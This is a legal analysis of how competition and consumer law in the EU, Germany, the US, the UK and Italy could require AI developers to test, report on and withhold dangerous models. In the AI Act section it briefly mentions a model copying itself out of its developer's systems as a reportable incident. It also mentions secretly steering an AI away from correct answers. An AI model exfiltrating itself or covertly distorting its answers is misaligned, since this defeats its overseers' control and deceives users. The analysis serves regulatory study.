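Suppose the EU's leading AI assistant has 70% of users, and its developer releases a new model without the safety testing the AI Act requires. A competition authority could try to treat the missing tests as the Bundeskartellamt treated Facebook's breach of the GDPR. The Facebook ruling concerned a national authority applying German law, but Van de Waerdt (2023) argues that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission.

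The authority would first have to define a market and prove dominance. A lasting share of 70% would normally be enough, since EU courts presume dominance above 50%. But the developer would argue that shares change quickly in AI, and that businesses can switch models more easily than people can leave a social network their friends use.

It would then need to establish the breach. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. If the duty to cooperate works as it did for privacy, a national competition authority would have to consult the AI Office and could not contradict its decisions. The authority could act first only if the AI Office was slow to reply or did not object. If the Commission brought the case itself, its competition and AI safety staff would still need to apply two different laws.

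The hardest part would be proving the link to market power. Under the strict version, the authority would have to show that the developer could skip the tests only because its customers had no alternative. That might be true of a developer with no serious rivals. But if the developer cut its testing short to release before a rival, the authority could hardly attribute that to a lack of competition.

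The authority would also have difficulty relying on comparisons with other developers. If rivals with less market power all test their models thoroughly, the authority has good evidence of what a competitive market would provide, but the presence of several strong rivals makes it harder to prove that the developer is dominant. If the rivals skip the same tests, the developer will argue that its dominance made no difference, much as Meta could point to other companies whose terms also allowed extensive data collection.

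An exclusionary theory would probably work better. Suppose the developer skips legally required tests that would have taken six weeks, and uses the time to sign long contracts with several hundred businesses. A rival that obeyed the law launches six weeks later, when those businesses are already committed. The authority could argue that the developer strengthened its position by breaking the law, which is not a normal method of competition. It would need evidence that the head start mattered, such as emails from customers who had been waiting for the rival's model.

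This theory fits Article 102 well because it depends on whether the shortcut won the developer customers, not on how dangerous the model was. It would work equally well if the developer had saved six weeks by ignoring a harmless paperwork rule.

The remedies would also follow competition law. The authority could order the developer to end the abuse, accept commitments from it or fine it. While the case continued, it could impose interim measures, which could in theory include pausing the sale of the model. But interim measures require a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, so a risk to public health would not be enough.

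### Section 19a and unfair terms

Germany has since made it easier to act against the largest technology companies. Section 19a of the German Competition Act, in force since January 2021, lets the Bundeskartellamt designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". Deceptive Design's *Abusive Conduct of Undertakings of Paramount Significance for Competition Across Markets* gives the criteria in English. They include the company's dominance in one or more markets, its financial strength and its vertical integration. The authority can then forbid certain practices even in markets where the company is not yet dominant.

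The Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy* describes two further advantages. The company must prove that its conduct is objectively justified, and its appeal goes straight to the Federal Court of Justice. Designation does not require proof of harm. When the court rejected Apple's appeal in March 2025, it held that the capacity to harm competition was enough, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. The federal economics ministry has told the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that the section is an effective tool.

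By the end of 2024 the authority had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. An AI developer on which thousands of other businesses depended might eventually qualify. The law firm Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026) reports that the authority discussed AI with experts in June 2025, but the concern was that a few large companies might control key stages of AI production.

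Most of the practices in section 19a, such as favouring one's own products or refusing to let other products connect, concern rivals. The authority can also forbid a designated company from giving other businesses too little information about the quality of a service, and this power matters for safety. If Microsoft sold an AI assistant to hospitals without telling them how often it invented medical facts or leaked data, the authority could have a good case. This is probably the strongest basis in the competition rules discussed here for a duty to share evaluation results. But the duty would protect only business customers, and Microsoft could send them the results privately instead of publishing them.

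The European Commission has also become more willing to pursue exploitative abuse, which it used to pursue only rarely. In March 2024 it fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for banning music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Commission called the rules unfair trading conditions because Apple did not need them to protect its commercial interests, and it set the fine partly to reflect non-financial harm. In November 2024 it fined Meta almost €798 million, partly for imposing unfair terms that let Meta use data from rival classified-advertising services.

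These cases suggest a modest use for Article 102 in AI safety. A dominant developer might forbid customers from testing its safeguards or publishing what they find. If the ban went further than the developer needed to prevent misuse, a competition authority could challenge it as an unfair term. As with type (3)(f) in the UK, such a challenge would help outside researchers test released products but not unreleased models.

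### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act, by contrast, places the strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines partly by possible harm to public health, safety and security. The people at risk don't have to be the provider's customers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can add other models with comparable capabilities or reach.

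All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models without systemic risk. Article 55 then requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
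- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. A company that signs it promises to write a safety framework, to send the AI Office a report on each model, and not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The company must also send a first report on an incident within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems. Meta refused to sign, but it must still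 comply with the Act by other means.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of these powers, the CMA most clearly lacks the power to order a model's withdrawal.

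The AI Act also has gaps. It generally does not cover a model that a company uses only internally and that is not essential to any product or service it offers others. It would probably also not cover a small company that further trained another developer's open model on virology data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Competition law would not fill either gap, since the internal model has no customers and the small company has no market power.

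### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, whether or not the company is dominant. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had passed this threshold as a search engine, with 159.1 million monthly search users. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties.

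OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the risks that its service creates for minors, people's physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the risk of spreading illegal content. It must repeat the assessment every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An independent auditor will check its compliance each year, and OpenAI must publish reports on the assessments and audits. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

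These duties also give outside researchers some access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and check whether its safeguards are adequate. Other researchers will have a right to data already public on ChatGPT's interface. This is more access than the DMA offers, but it does not include a right to test unreleased models.

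It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a system related to search, which would bring its risks into OpenAI's assessment. If it doesn't count, a request for help with a pathogen might fall outside the assessment whenever ChatGPT answered from its training alone. The AI Act would still apply to the underlying model.

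The two laws compare with the six duties as follows:

| Duty | AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT's search function |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The code requires a framework for the AI Office, and a public summary only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | OpenAI must publish reports on its risks and how it reduces them |
| Publish evaluation results | Results go mainly to the AI Office | Public risk and audit reports may include some results |
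| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes | Risk assessment before launching critical features, but no specific capability tests |
| Give outside testers access | The Commission can appoint experts; the code requires outside evaluators in many cases | Yearly audit, and access to data for approved researchers |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, to the AI Office | No general duty |
| Withhold a model whose risk is too high | The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it | OpenAI must reduce the risks, but the law has no express power to recall a model |

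### What competition law could add

The clearest gap is the lack of public information. A hospital cannot compare two models using reports that only the AI Office has read. Section 19a could help business customers get test results from a designated company, and Article 102 could stop a dominant developer from suppressing test results its customers had produced. Both would support the EU's safety laws without requiring a competition authority to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

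Competition law also lets companies recover losses caused by an abuse of dominance. If a dominant developer unlawfully skipped its tests and this was an abuse, a rival that lost contracts as a result could sue for damages. The AI Act creates no compensation claim of its own. The risk of being sued might make a dominant developer more careful, but the rival would recover only its lost profits, and the people whom the tests should have protected would need to sue under other laws.

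A developer facing both kinds of case would object that it was being punished twice. In *bpost* (2022), which concerned a Belgian postal company, the Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority could pursue a company over conduct that another regulator had already dealt with. This was allowed only if the law made the possibility of two penalties clear in advance, the authorities coordinated their cases and brought them close together in time, and the combined penalty matched the seriousness of the conduct. A competition authority could therefore bring a case after the AI Office had penalised a developer, but it would need to identify harm to competition that the AI Office's penalty had not already addressed.

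## What could the United States do without a designation regime?

The United States has no law that lets an authority designate a powerful technology company and then write rules for it. The nearest substitute is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which the FTC can enforce against most companies, whatever their size. The FTC could use section 5 to hold a developer to a safety promise, and a settlement could impose testing, outside assessments and incident reports for up to 20 years. But the FTC could not easily force a developer to make such a promise. Since June 2026, the president has also been free to dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to bring a case.

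### Two bans in one section

When Congress passed the Act in 1914, section 5 banned only "unfair methods of competition". In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court rejected an FTC order against a company that advertised a slimming remedy made from thyroid extract as safe. The FTC had found that people could not safely take the remedy without medical supervision, but it had not shown that the advertisements hurt any competitor. Congress had to add a separate ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938 so that the FTC could protect customers directly. With dangerous models, the CMA would have a problem similar to the one the FTC had before 1938.

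The FTC Act does not define an unfair method of competition. Under the FTC's November 2022 policy statement, the conduct must go beyond competing on the merits, for instance by being coercive, deceptive or exclusionary, and must tend to harm competitive conditions. The FTC does not have to prove monopoly power.

*FTC v. R.F. Keppel* (1934) would help the FTC in a safety case. Keppel sold sweets to children in packs that worked as a small lottery, and manufacturers that refused to do the same lost sales. The Supreme Court let the FTC ban the practice. A developer that skips tests its rivals run may gain a similar advantage. But in the 1980s appeals courts overturned several FTC orders that relied on a broad reading of "unfair methods of competition", so a court today would probably want evidence that skipping the tests won the developer business.

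The second ban contains two tests. In a comment to the FTC, the American media-policy group Free Press (2026) says the test for deception requires a company to have made a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to identify anyone the company actually deceived.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

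### Could releasing a dangerous model be unfair?

In December 2023 the FTC used the unfairness test against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, alleging that it had deployed an AI facial recognition system without first checking its accuracy. Rite Aid used the system to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed or accused people who had been wrongly matched. The settlement barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required it to test any later system before deployment. These terms come close to the duties to test and to withhold, which the CMA would struggle to impose. But because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whether the FTC's theory was sound.

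The injured people do not have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. A federal appeals court held that the website's owner had caused the injury, even though other people committed the fraud. By the same reasoning, someone who died in an epidemic and had never used an AI assistant could count as an injured consumer, a protection that UK conduct requirements do not offer.

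The word "likely" would cause more trouble. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but an attack in any one year is very unlikely. In a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC argued that a small chance of severe harm could be enough. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in a preliminary ruling in 2016 and said that "likely" did not cover something with a low likelihood. The FTC would therefore find it much easier to act on harms that have already happened.

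For a company that is not yet under an FTC order, the three tests apply to the six duties as follows:

| Duty | Deceptive practice | Unfair practice | Unfair method of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Cannot force publication, but can punish false claims in a framework | Very weak, since a missing document alone injures nobody | Very weak |
| Publish evaluation results | Covers false or misleading results, but rarely silence | Arguable if the company hid a serious danger | Arguable if false results won business |
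| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Only if the company said that it would test or had tested | Arguable, on the Rite Aid theory | Arguable if skipping tests won business |
| Give outside testers access | Only if the company promised access | Weak | Weak |
| Report serious incidents | Only if the company promised reports | Arguable if a warning would have let people protect themselves | Weak |
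| Withhold a model whose risk is too high | Only if the company promised to withhold it | Possible, but hard to prove for unlikely disasters | Weak |

### From a broken promise to a 20-year order

Meta's privacy orders show how the deception route works. Facebook, as Meta was then called, told users they could limit who saw their information. In December 2009 it changed the site so that some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became public. The FTC investigated and in November 2011 accused the company of deception. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the FTC made the settlement final in August 2012 after a public consultation.

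The FTC's order against Facebook was to last 20 years. It banned false claims about privacy and required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and pay an outside assessor to check it every two years. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act. Once an order is in force, each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, as of 2025.

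The outside assessments did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app developer collected data on up to 87 million people and passed it to the political consultancy. PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The full story became public in March 2018, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order.

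Under the new order, Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and report incidents involving the data of 500 or more users. Its board needed an independent privacy committee, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance. The assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers said. A similar order about model safety would cover testing before release, outside access and incident reports. It could also require a written safety framework, though the assessments would go to the FTC, not the public.

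In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had still not fully complied with the order. It proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the company's privacy programme met the order's requirements. Meta went to court to block the proposal. By then, more than eleven years had passed since the FTC's first complaint, while a frontier model may be out of date within months.

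An AI safety order would also need to be more precise than Facebook's first one. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it required a "reasonable" security programme without stating what the company had to do. The FTC would probably have to specify the tests, how often the developer must run them, and which results require action.

### Are safety frameworks specific enough?

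Some sentences in a safety framework would be easy to enforce. If a developer says it tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and it ran no such test, the statement is false. A promise to withhold any model that passes a defined threshold until named safeguards are in place is also fairly clear. But "We take safety seriously" is what lawyers call puffery, a boast too vague to mislead a reasonable customer.

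A developer can usually revise its safety framework. If it openly raises a risk threshold a month before releasing a model, the FTC would find it hard to argue that anyone who bought the model afterwards was misled.

The FTC has recently argued for a narrow reading of deception. The District of Columbia is suing ExxonMobil and other oil companies for allegedly misleading consumers about climate change. Newsroom America's *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case* (2026) reports that the FTC has filed a brief supporting the companies. The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* argues that advertisements about a company's reputation are puffery and that a "pure omission" is not deceptive. It also objects to judging a company by its combined messages over many years, and argues that the court cannot presume the statements mattered to buyers.

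A developer's lawyers could use each of these arguments, because few customers read a safety framework, much of it concerns harm to people other than customers, and leaving out a bad test result is an omission. The FTC would have a stronger case over a safety claim in sales material, especially if a bank or hospital had asked about it before buying. The brief could also weaken local enforcement, since the District's consumer law requires its courts to give weight to the FTC's interpretation.

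### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or White House Accord. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though later accounts name SpaceX instead of xAI. The Accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as biological and cyber threats, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all this work.

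The FTC can act against a company over a promise even if the promise was voluntary. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, including a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary code for online advertisers. The FTC could obtain the penalty because Google was already under a privacy order.

The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

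The promise to hire an auditor is specific enough to check. The FTC would have a straightforward case against a company that told business customers an independent auditor had examined its models when none had. If the company instead hired its auditor late, the FTC would have to show that the original promise misled customers and affected their choices.

The duty to have "robust" controls is too vague to enforce on its own. The standards due in January could help if the companies publish them and include measurable terms, such as a list of tests that every model must pass.

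The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* show why the details of a promise matter. Google and six other companies signed them in 2023, promising to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published a summary of its safety tests only weeks later. It had called the release experimental, so it could argue that the promise did not yet apply.

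### The FTC's record on AI

Until 2026, the FTC's AI initiatives largely concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do (*FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, 2026). In April 2025, for example, the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general text. A false evaluation result for a frontier model would be the same kind of claim.

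The FTC can also gather information without alleging a breach. In September 2025 it used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. This power is weaker than the CMA's under section 69 of the DMCC Act, because it lets the FTC demand written answers about tests a company has already run but does not expressly let it order new ones.

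At the same time, the FTC was reviewing past orders that might burden AI innovation, as the Trump administration had instructed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A 20-year order can therefore end much sooner if the agency's leaders change their minds.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that because companies market AI as giving the best answer it can, secretly steering it away from a correct answer could be deceptive. The proposal excludes ordinary errors, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that "hallucinations" alone would raise no concern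 under section 5.

The proposal came from an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The FTC (2026) argued that section 5 overrides state laws that conflict with it, and gave Colorado's AI Act as an example. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that companies are more likely to deceive people by breaking such laws than by obeying them. The International Center for Law & Economics thought the FTC's argument fitted poorly with the FTC Act. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

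The reasoning in the FTC's proposed policy statement could help a future safety case. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) observes that this reasoning extends deception from claims about a product to the model's design. If marketing can imply a promise of accuracy, it might also imply that the developer has checked for obvious dangers. But in its brief for the oil companies, the FTC took a much narrower view of what customers infer from a company's messages, and a developer would ask the court to adopt that view.

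### Why a general safety rule would probably fail

The FTC could try to write a rule requiring every frontier developer to test its models, instead of pursuing companies one by one. Its attempt to ban non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival, suggests that a rule based on unfair competition would not survive a court challenge. The FTC adopted the ban in April 2024. That August a Texas judge set it aside nationwide, ruling that the agency had no power to make substantive rules about unfair methods of competition. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025.

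The FTC clearly can make rules about unfair or deceptive practices, but Congress has made the procedure slow. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

Two Supreme Court decisions add to the difficulty. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. A Florida judge relied on the doctrine when he blocked the non-compete ban for one company, and a national testing regime for frontier AI would face the same objection. *Loper Bright* (2024) told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so a court would decide for itself whether "unfair" covers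 the release of an untested model. An ordinary deception case is much safer, because courts have accepted the basic test for decades.

Presidential control affects every kind of case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the law that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for cause. It calls at-will removal "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities". A president could press the FTC to enforce the Accord or, to speed up releases, dismiss commissioners who brought a case. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it issued the July proposal, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies.

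The FTC would also need technical help. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the Commerce Department announced them, not the FTC. The FTC would have to borrow testing expertise or hire its own experts.

### Safety terms in antitrust remedies

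A US court can also impose conduct duties on a company that has broken antitrust law. These duties must aim to end the violation and restore competition, so judges have included security terms mainly to make a competition remedy safe to carry out.

In the Justice Department's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google must share some search data with qualified competitors. He also barred exclusive distribution deals for products including the Gemini app. To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. Google must protect users' privacy before it hands over data about them. The remedies do not require Google to test Gemini for dangerous capabilities.

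Earlier orders had similar limits. Microsoft's settlement with the Justice Department, which a court approved in 2002, made the company share technical information with other software makers but let it hold back details that would weaken antivirus or encryption systems. In October 2024, the judge in Epic Games' case against Google ordered the company to open its Play store to rival app stores but let it take reasonable steps to keep them secure.

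If a court ordered an AI developer to share a model with rivals as an antitrust remedy, it could also require each recipient to protect the model from theft, and perhaps to test it before release, because sharing the model would create the risk. The court would have little basis for ordering the same tests for dangers unrelated to the antitrust violation.

The government would also have to win the case first, which can take years. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost at trial in November 2025. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* describes business groups urging an appeals court not to revive the suit.

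## What have competition authorities already done about AI risks?

When competition authorities have acted over false answers, unclear risks or poor user control in AI products, they have mostly used consumer protection law, which applies to companies of any size. They have used market-power rules mainly to help rivals and publishers. No authority appears to have used either kind of law to make a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities. Much of the evidence comes from the CMA and its Italian counterpart, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), because both enforce consumer law as well as competition law.

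### The CMA's foundation model principles

The CMA began a review of foundation models in May 2023. That September it proposed seven principles for model developers and deployers. Five were mainly about competition: access to key inputs, a diversity of business models, choice in how businesses use models, flexibility to switch between them, and fair dealing. The other two were closer to safety. The accountability principle would make developers and deployers responsible for the outputs they provide to consumers, and the transparency principle would have them tell consumers and businesses about the risks and limitations of model outputs.

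By April 2024 the CMA had cut its list to six principles, set out in techUK's *The UK's Competition Authority seeks to address concerns in markets for AI*, and flexibility was no longer a separate principle. According to Wiggin, the CMA also strengthened the accountability principle, stressing that firms throughout the supply chain must adopt responsible practices to reduce harm to consumers. The CMA's *Update Paper* presents the principles as necessary for effective competition and consumer protection.

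The principles have no legal force. A developer that hid its model's limitations would break the transparency principle, but the CMA could act only if the developer had also broken competition or consumer law. The principles were more useful as a guide to the CMA's own plans. SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models* reports that the CMA would consider developments in foundation models when choosing which digital activities to investigate under the new regime. The CMA later chose search, mobile platforms and business software, so it has examined AI assistants only as part of those investigations.

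The CMA also kept its first review narrow, leaving out security, online safety and data protection, according to Silicon UK's *UK’s Foundation Model Review Warns Of AI Risks*. Wiggin adds that the CMA meant its principles to complement the government's AI principles, which included safety and security. This suggests the CMA saw the wider safety of models as a matter for the government's framework.

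The heads of the CMA, the European Commission's competition arm and the two US antitrust agencies made a similar division in July 2024. Their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) gave three principles for protecting competition: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. In a separate short passage on harm to consumers, they warned that companies might deceptively use people's data to train models. Only the CMA and the US agencies promised to watch for such harm, because only they had consumer protection powers.

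### Personal AI agents in Britain

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks for someone, such as comparing prices and placing an order. In early 2026 the CMA published a discussion paper on agents, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises in *AI and Consumer Markets*. One of the CMA's concerns was that an agent might steer its user towards whatever earned the most for the company running it. Greenberg Traurig thought the CMA might use competition law, SMS conduct requirements or consumer law against this.

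The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, is based only on consumer law. It tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. Businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect the customers' decisions. They should also test the agent before deploying it, have a person regularly check its work, and correct problems quickly. If an agent handles refunds, for example, someone with suitable experience should review its exchanges with customers to make sure that it respects their legal rights.

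*CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), by the law firm RPC, notes that the guidance is not legally binding. But the CMA warned that businesses may break the law if they fail to take appropriate steps to train their agents. This warning is as close as the CMA has come to asking for tests before release. Such tests would show whether an agent misleads customers or denies them refunds, but a model that was very good at planning cyberattacks could still pass them all.

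The guidance was mainly for businesses that use agents to serve their customers. By the autumn, large technology companies were preparing to offer personal agents to the public. On 30 October the CMA published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), with the three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. The regulators explained how existing law applies to personal agents and how they would work together as more people used them.

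On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter described their joint work and what they expected of companies bringing agents to market. It also complained that, although some companies had talked to the regulators early and constructively, engagement had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore 2026). The regulators could do little more than complain, because consumer law does not require a company to consult the CMA before it launches a product.

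Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) explains that Muse can shop, book trips and manage appointments by working through websites and apps. Meta says Muse asks for the user's approval before important steps such as buying something or sending an email. Over 10 million people had set up a Muse agent within six weeks of its North American release.

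Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the UK launch. The two discussed how Meta's terms and conditions should reflect people's statutory rights, and Meta changed the terms to make them fairer. In its statement on launch day, the CMA set out what it expects from any supplier of a personal agent:

- **Risks and limitations.** The supplier should make people aware of these when they buy the agent or sign up for it, and give them the right information at the right time while they use it.
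- **Access and autonomy.** People should be able to understand what might happen if they give the agent more access to their information or more freedom to act for them.
- **User control.** People must be able to control the agent easily. They should know how to make choices and how each choice will affect what the agent does.
- **Terms and conditions.** These should match the marketing and the way the agent works, and should not surprise people about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

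The CMA added that suppliers must understand the risks, act on them, and keep their customers' safety and security central to the agent's design. This standard is demanding and goes beyond giving people information. However, the statement did not specify any test, safety threshold or duty to report incidents. The CMA also left part of the work to customers, advising them to check the agent's permissions regularly and perhaps to start slowly. With the other three regulators, it set up an online form where people can report problems with Muse or other agents.

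It is hard to judge how much Meta conceded because the CMA did not say which terms Meta had changed. The CMA did not formally approve Muse. It is still talking to Meta and says it will act if it has concerns. Meta made its most concrete commitment on monitoring to another regulator, the ICO, which announced in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme, which is also voluntary, will let the ICO follow the technology and users' experience of it.

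### Fines without going to court

Meta had good reason to listen to the CMA. Until 6 April 2025, the CMA had to go to court to enforce consumer law, which made enforcement much slower, as Taylor Wessing explains. It can now decide for itself whether a company has broken the law, order the company to stop, make it compensate customers, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher.

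This power also covers companies too small for the SMS regime. If a company with sales of £5 million a year misled British consumers, the CMA could fine it up to £500,000 without proving that the company had any market power.

The CMA cannot use this power to punish conduct from before April 2025. It also said that it would focus at first on the worst practices, such as aggressive selling, objectively false information and fake reviews. Those priorities would cover a developer that advertised a safety test it had never run, but not one whose warnings were merely vague. Taylor Wessing had seen no large fines by late 2025, and the CMA does not appear to have fined an AI developer under the power since then.

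### False answers in Italy

The Italian authority has gone further than the CMA by opening formal cases against AI developers. In June 2025 it began investigating DeepSeek over "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes present as fact. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”* gives the legal basis as Articles 20 to 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, on unfair and misleading commercial practices. The authority did not need to show that DeepSeek was dominant, which it would have had little chance of doing.

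*Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, describes the DeepSeek case in detail. DeepSeek had told users only that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only", and had not translated that notice into Italian. It argued that no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already working to reduce them.

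The authority closed the case on 16 December 2025 in return for commitments, which Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) describes as binding. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. It promised to:

- show a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, and another on the registration page;
- add a further warning when a conversation turns to law, medicine or money;
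- translate its terms and conditions into Italian;
- reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and letting it consult reputable outside sources.

The last commitment is the most interesting for AI safety because it affects how DeepSeek trains its models. The authority's initial complaint was about a missing warning, and DeepSeek promised to improve the product to end the investigation. The case therefore does not establish that the authority could have ordered the same work, and GALA's account mentions no target for how far the error rate must fall.

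On 30 April 2026 the authority announced the results of this case and two similar ones, against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), all three companies agreed to clearer warnings, and the authority did not find that any had broken the law. The company behind NOVA AI also agreed to explain that the service only gives people one place to use several other companies' chatbots. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* suggests that the commitments set a benchmark for adequate warnings.

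The DeepSeek case also caused a dispute between regulators. The AGCM asked Italy's communications authority for an opinion, but that authority declined because it thought DeepSeek fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. It also reserved the right to bring its own case. The AGCM replied that DeepSeek's web search was optional and that consumer law applied either way. It then concluded the case itself despite the disagreement.

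In the United States, the FTC has likewise used its ban on deceptive practices against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do.

### Where authorities have used market-power rules

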